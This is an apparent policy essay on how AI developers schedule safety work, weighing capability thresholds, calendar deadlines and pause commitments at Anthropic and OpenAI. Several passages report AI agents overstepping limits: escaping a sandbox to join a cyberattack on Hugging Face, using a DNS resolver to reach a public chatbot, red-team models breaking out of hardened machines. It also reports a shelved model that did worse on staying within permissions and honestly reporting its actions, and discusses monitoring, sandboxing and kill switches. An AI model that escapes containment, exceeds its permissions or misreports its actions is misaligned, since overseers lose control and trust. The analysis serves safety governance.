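When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it reduced its reliance on the AI R&D-4 threshold. Its policy required a written argument, for any model that reached the threshold, that any misaligned goals the model had did not pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic promised to write a report to this standard for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. Staff would therefore no longer have to settle borderline cases to comply with the policy.

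Google DeepMind's alert thresholds give testers more time, but the testers still have to judge how capable a model is. The safety cases that OpenAI called for in September 2026 go further, since they don't depend on detecting a particular ability.

Some thresholds are easier to recognize than others. In September, OpenAI concluded that one of its models had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. Testers can let a model attack a computer system they control and see whether it gets in. It is harder to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, because testers can't safely let it try, or whether it could do several weeks of a researcher's work, because they can't fit that work into an afternoon.

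### The rewording of April 2026

Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 still defined dramatic acceleration as two years of AI progress in one year. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that AI had made researchers twice as productive. On 2 April, Anthropic specified that it meant the first. It described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy.

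Whether the threshold has been reached can depend on whether it is read as measuring researchers' productivity or the pace of AI progress. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast. In the survey about Opus 4.6, employees' estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. If the threshold had been about productivity, Anthropic might already have reached it. It probably hadn't reached the threshold for the pace of AI progress, since its best estimate, in which it had low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year.

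The clearer wording did not make the pace easier to measure. METR's November estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, so it couldn't show whether progress at Anthropic had doubled. Anthropic would also have to judge whether automated research was a plausible main cause, rather than the extra computing power Tadepalli suspected.

Anthropic has been more confident about the other part of the threshold, replacing its research staff. It judged that a later model, Claude Opus 5, was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Some of that confidence probably comes from the new policy's much higher bar, which is replacing the whole research staff rather than one entry-level researcher.

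### What it costs to act under doubt

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that a safety buffer exists to deal with this kind of doubt. A company that adds safeguards as soon as it can't rule out danger doesn't need to know exactly where the danger begins. Anthropic did this in May 2025, and the burden seems to have been reasonable. Its filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. The company also added more than 100 security controls, many of which were already good practice elsewhere.

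Acting early also gave Anthropic time to find mistakes. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web reports that the filters did not cover the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback until April 2026, eleven months after the company introduced the filters. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A company that waits for proof of danger before switching on its safeguards will discover such gaps when its models are already dangerous.

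The strength of this reply depends on how burdensome the safeguard is. Let *p* be the chance that a model is over the threshold, *H* the harm the safeguard would prevent if it is, and *B* the burden of the safeguard. The safeguard is worth using if *pH* > *B*, or *p* > *B*/*H*. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm is 100 units, the burden of a filter is 2, and the burden of holding the model back for a year is 40. The filter is worth using if *p* is above 2%, but holding the model back is worthwhile only if *p* is above 40%. A survey that shows only that *p* is below 50% gives a fairly strong reason to use the filter but barely helps in deciding whether to hold the model back.

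Ambiguity therefore causes the most harm at the higher thresholds, where the safeguards are most expensive. Writing an extra report for every model takes little work, so Anthropic could promise to do it regardless of the test results. It could not make the same promise about security against state-backed thieves, and the cost of that security helps explain the pressure on testers that Karnofsky described.

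If a company leaves a generous buffer and strengthens its safeguards whenever it is unsure, outsiders can no longer infer from that decision that a model is dangerous. The safeguards may also stay in place indefinitely, because a test that can't show that a model is above the threshold may not be able to show that it is below. In September 2026, according to WDBO, Anthropic said that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research. This didn't settle whether the 2025 safeguards had been necessary, because they were mainly meant to stop novices.

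### What a date can settle

A calendar deadline avoids these arguments about when the work is due, but only because it ignores whether the company's models have become dangerous. Suppose Anthropic had set a deadline of December 2025 for its biology filters. It could have released Opus 4 without them in May 2025 and still been on schedule, even though its trial couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. With a deadline of December 2023, it would have had the filters ready long before its tests gave any reason for concern.

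Dates are more useful for scheduling the tests. A company can start a laboratory trial every six months without first agreeing that its latest model looks dangerous. The results will still cover only the models available at the time of the trial, so the company will have to use quicker tests and its own judgment for anything it has built since.

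## What happens when the work is not ready

A safety team can fall behind on either kind of goal. If it misses a calendar deadline, it can set a new one, and nothing else in the company has to change. A capability-based milestone was meant to be harder to postpone, because the company promised to hold its models back until the safeguards were ready.

### Leike's answer in 2023

Filan asked Leike what would happen if, by mid-2027, AI was good enough to do alignment research but the team still hadn't met its goal, perhaps because some of the research had proved harder than expected. Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public. After that, much would depend on the state of the world. The team might find a way to get more time, or decide that its approach was misguided and try another. He conceded that this was "a pretty high-level answer".

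He didn't explain how his team would get more time. The team didn't decide when OpenAI trained or released new models, so it could gain time only if the company's leaders, its competitors or governments chose to slow down.

Leike thought that even a failure would be useful, because experts would learn something from it about how hard alignment is. He worried more about not knowing whether the team had failed. If everyone agreed that a system wasn't aligned enough, he expected nobody would deploy it. He found it scarier to imagine a capable system that most people thought was "probably fine" while a few experts were still quite worried. A rule that stops development only when people agree there is a danger wouldn't help in that case.

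### The promise to pause and its exception

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, training had to wait if the protection against theft was late, which settled a question Leike had left open. Other developers made similar promises, and METR lists commitments to halt development among the common elements of their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* also recommends that companies set thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards are missing.

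The company has to wait from when the model reaches the threshold until the safeguard is ready. In the notation of the earlier formula, this wait is *S* + *L* − *T*. It is six months in the invented example where the model arrives in January 2027.

A company that waits six months may lose its lead to one that doesn't. METR discussed this problem in its first essay on responsible scaling policies, which Karnofsky quotes at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. It proposed an exception that would let a developer continue if it believed other companies' models posed unacceptably high risks and had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation.

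While using the exception, the developer would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for every company, including itself. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own development was no longer safe. It would also have to keep testing its models and prioritize protective measures.

Anthropic's policy had always contained a similar warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping comparable ones. Karnofsky considered waiting to introduce the new policy until Anthropic needed this exception. He decided against it because he expected that nobody would react with the alarm METR had hoped for, and that other developers would learn they could abandon such promises when keeping them became inconvenient.

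Anthropic therefore removed its commitment to pause in February 2026, before it had to either pause or use the exception. Under the new policy, if it goes ahead with high-risk models, it must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report. It must also discuss how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The company still has to account for its decision, much as METR proposed.

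Karnofsky says this doesn't mean that Anthropic will proceed whatever the risk. He wouldn't want it to build high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative, but he doesn't want it to have promised a pause when there is no such alternative.

### Whether it helps to stop alone

Karnofsky's main objection to a lone pause is that some companies not far behind the leaders would see it as an opportunity rather than a warning. For this reason, he doesn't think the AI race fits the common comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all sides held back but each has a reason not to. A rival's pause would probably make it easier for these companies to raise money and recruit staff. The company that paused might also lose influence, since a proposal to stop a race is most credible when it comes from whoever is winning.

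How long a pause delays the danger depends on how far ahead the leading company is. Suppose the leading company pauses for six months and its closest rival is four months behind. For four months, no company has a model above the threshold. Then the rival has one, and a thief who can't steal the leader's model can try to steal the rival's. If the rival were two years behind, the pause would delay the danger by the full six months.

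A pause by one company can still reduce risk when each company is a separate source of danger. If two companies each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model and causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%. If one stopped and the other carried on as before, the chance would fall to 5%. But the benefit would shrink if the other company used the opportunity to expand or skip precautions.

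Some people hope that a pause would alert governments to the danger. Karnofsky thinks this could work in some circumstances, but not when the old policy would have required a pause. He expects that a company that stopped then, when a model might still be in the zone of ambiguity, would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and that its competitors would continue.

He also objects that the threat of a pause puts pressure on the testers. Outside reviewers could reduce that problem because they wouldn't share the company's incentives. Anthropic wants regular outside reviews, but it has committed to them only above a very high capability level. Karnofsky explains that the company has little experience with such reviews and would have little recourse if a reviewer with access to its secrets judged it unreasonably in public. Reviewers without ties to Anthropic are also hard to find, since many of its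 employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to their organizations.

Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and he has described them in a private document. But he has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule, because so much depends on the political situation and on what evidence would persuade people.

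#### What is left without the stop

A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and had told the commenter in almost every conversation to hold the company to its thresholds. The commenter accepted that the text had always allowed revisions but still regarded the change as a broken promise, and thought Anthropic had replaced concrete if-then commitments with "positive milestone setting". Karnofsky agrees that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had firmly committed to pause, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for such policies.

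A team working toward a capability-based milestone doesn't know when its work is due. It accepts that uncertainty because the company will hold back the model if the safeguard is late. If the company no longer has to do so, the model can go ahead without the safeguard. Critics can fairly say that the milestone is then no more binding than a calendar goal, and it gives outsiders no date on which to check the team's progress.

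When Anthropic removed the commitment, it partly met this objection by publishing a roadmap that gave staff dates to work toward. The thresholds still help determine what the company must analyze and disclose. But if a security project runs a year late, neither the date nor the disclosure protects the model from theft during that year.

A company could make a narrower promise, such as delaying a release for up to three months or stopping only when it knows how to build the missing safeguard. Karnofsky's objections are stronger against a pause that could last years while engineers attempt something nobody has done before than against a six-week wait for a filter. A promise with a three-month limit would be easier to keep, but the limit could expire before the hardest work was finished.

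Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of this sort of policy. Within a few months, OpenAI had paused twice, though mostly for other reasons.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down.

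OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with possible internet access, and later allowed some to resume after checking them one by one. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this pause on 18 August, after it had ended. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, while researchers used smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for evidence of alignment.

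During the same weeks, OpenAI found early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 7 August, the company began requiring extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It also required its strictest security for work on Astra. Many jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, though safety and alignment work had priority.

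OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. If the system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the job unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company said its new security work had caused great cost and delay to its research.

The new safeguards failed on 20 September. An agent taking a test of its ability to search for information wasn't supposed to have internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. The agent used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn points out that this was the first such escape OpenAI had acknowledged since announcing its improvements in August.

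OpenAI stopped running its most capable models. It said it would resume training only after confirming that the gap was closed and making further attempts of its own to break the system. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company also warned it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

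The second failure shows the risk of ending a pause before anyone knows whether the repair has worked. A condition for restarting, such as withstanding a demanding attack on the system, is more useful than a fixed number of weeks, but it depends on how good the attack is. OpenAI tested its defenses during the first pause, and an agent still found a way through a month after the company announced them.

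OpenAI then made its tests harder. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline training environment and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. Those models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is better for a company to learn of these weaknesses from its own test than from the victim of an attack, but the results show how much work remained after two pauses.

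OpenAI also made it easier to stop quickly. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that stops the output automatically if the system itself fails. When staff can stop one suspicious job in seconds, they don't have to choose between ignoring an alarm and shutting down all research. In the earlier formula for acting under doubt, this lowers the burden *B*, so a smaller chance of danger is enough to justify a stop. Stopping quickly doesn't help much if the missing safeguard is a new alignment method that may take years to find.

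### The shelved model and the new reviews

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been expected in ChatGPT and the company's coding product, Codex, in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the problem was safety. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than the previous one on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other how it reported its own actions.

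Comparing a model with an earlier one avoids some of the difficulty of deciding where danger begins, because testers can give both the same tasks and see which behaves better. But this doesn't show that the earlier model was safe enough, and a more capable model may do more damage even if it misbehaves no more often. In this case, stopping also didn't leave OpenAI without its next product for long, since it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

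OpenAI has since added reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also requires safety cases. In September, it described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because models behave in new ways at each level of capability.

Under these reviews, the safety work has to be ready whenever someone wants to move a model to the next stage, regardless of the date or whether the model has crossed a particular threshold. This makes it harder to overlook a model with modest abilities and bad behavior. But a product team waiting to release a model has an interest in how the review turns out, so the reviews don't remove the pressure Karnofsky described.

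### What set off the stops

The table compares OpenAI's decisions with the pause on general releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November.

| Stop | What led to it | What the company wanted before going on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | The attack on Hugging Face | Stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run | The attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Evidence from smaller runs |
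| OpenAI's second training pause | An agent's escape on 20 September | A confirmed repair and more attempts to break the system |
| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in two alignment evaluations | A model that met its standards |
| Anthropic's release pause | Safety and security measures had fallen behind | Time for them to catch up |

None of these stops came from a calendar deadline. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the most clearly linked to a threshold set in advance. OpenAI tightened its rules in early August because Astra might be at the Critical level in the company's *Preparedness Framework v2*. It formally concluded that Astra was at that level more than three weeks later. The threshold therefore worked somewhat as its supporters hope, by making the company act before it was sure.

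Judgment still mattered. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, but the company's top leadership can reject the recommendation, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI also let some training and testing of Astra continue where the stricter security was already in place.

The attack on Hugging Face showed a limit of capability thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical. The agents that carried out the attack were therefore below the level at which the framework required safeguards during development. A model can get out of one badly protected sandbox without being able to break into many well-protected systems. The harm depended on what the agents tried to do and how well OpenAI had contained them, as well as on their ability.

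These events partly support Karnofsky's view. Anthropic paused its releases nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, so a company can pause without having committed to it in advance. OpenAI's training pauses lasted only two weeks and eleven days respectively, which fits his prediction that companies wouldn't slow down much on their own. The pauses were too short to show whether competitors would have taken advantage of a long one.

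The critics can answer that OpenAI's managers paused training after someone discovered an attack or an escape. If a foreign state quietly copied a model's weights, or a scheming model sabotaged research without leaving obvious signs, people might not notice until it was too late to respond. A rule set in advance is most valuable for these dangers because it doesn't wait for a visible failure. Karnofsky's objection that the rule would be very burdensome to follow also applies to these dangers, since strong security and reliable alignment are among the hardest safeguards to build.

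#### Models that may never be ready

Some employees doubt that more time would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on a widening gap between AI's power and people's ability to control it. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training more powerful models.

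Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use or offer only narrower products with limited outside access. Either choice would reduce misuse by customers. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, so not selling a dangerous model isn't enough to make it safe. Anthropic made a similar point in its response to Mills and said it might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

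If these employees are right, neither a later date nor a higher threshold solves the problem, because both help only if the safeguard is eventually ready. A plan also needs to state what happens if researchers conclude that they can't build the safeguard, and who has the authority to end a project that has already cost a lot of money.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

A government could slow every developer in its country at once, which would reduce the disadvantage of stopping. If it delayed a dangerous capability by *d* months, the safety work would be ready in time if *S* + *L* ≤ *T* + *d*. In the earlier example, where the security work finishes six months after the model arrives, a six-month delay would close the gap. A capability-based milestone would then fall due six months later, while a team with a calendar deadline would keep its date and have less risk of finishing after the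 capability arrives.

Karnofsky favors rules loosely modeled on the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Developers would have to make a case that the risks from their models were low, but they could choose how to keep those risks low. He thinks governments currently find it much easier to require what companies already do than something new. If so, OpenAI's recent practices may make regulation more likely. A legislator who wanted every developer to train models offline, or to be able to stop them within a minute, could point to a leading company that already does both.

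The AI Futures Project has called for an industry-wide pause, and Anthropic plans to publish options for controlling the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. This is a calendar deadline for a policy paper, so Anthropic could meet it without any government gaining new powers. Still, a detailed proposal from a leading developer would give officials a starting point and show what kind of slowdown the company would accept.

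In September 2026, the US government showed little sign of imposing a slowdown. According to Condon, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for one, and lawmakers were pressing AI companies to take more time over safety. President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. He said this after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so Karnofsky was probably right to doubt that a unilateral pause without such an incident would have changed the government's mind.

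A government that wanted to slow development would face the same choice as a safety team. It could order a pause of fixed length, which companies could plan around, but the pause would end even if the safeguards weren't ready. Or it could pause development until developers passed a test, which might take years if nobody knew how to pass it or people disagreed about what the result meant. Legislators could combine the two by requiring a test and setting a date for a vote on whether to continue the pause. The vote would at least make legislators publicly responsible if they let development resume before the work was done.
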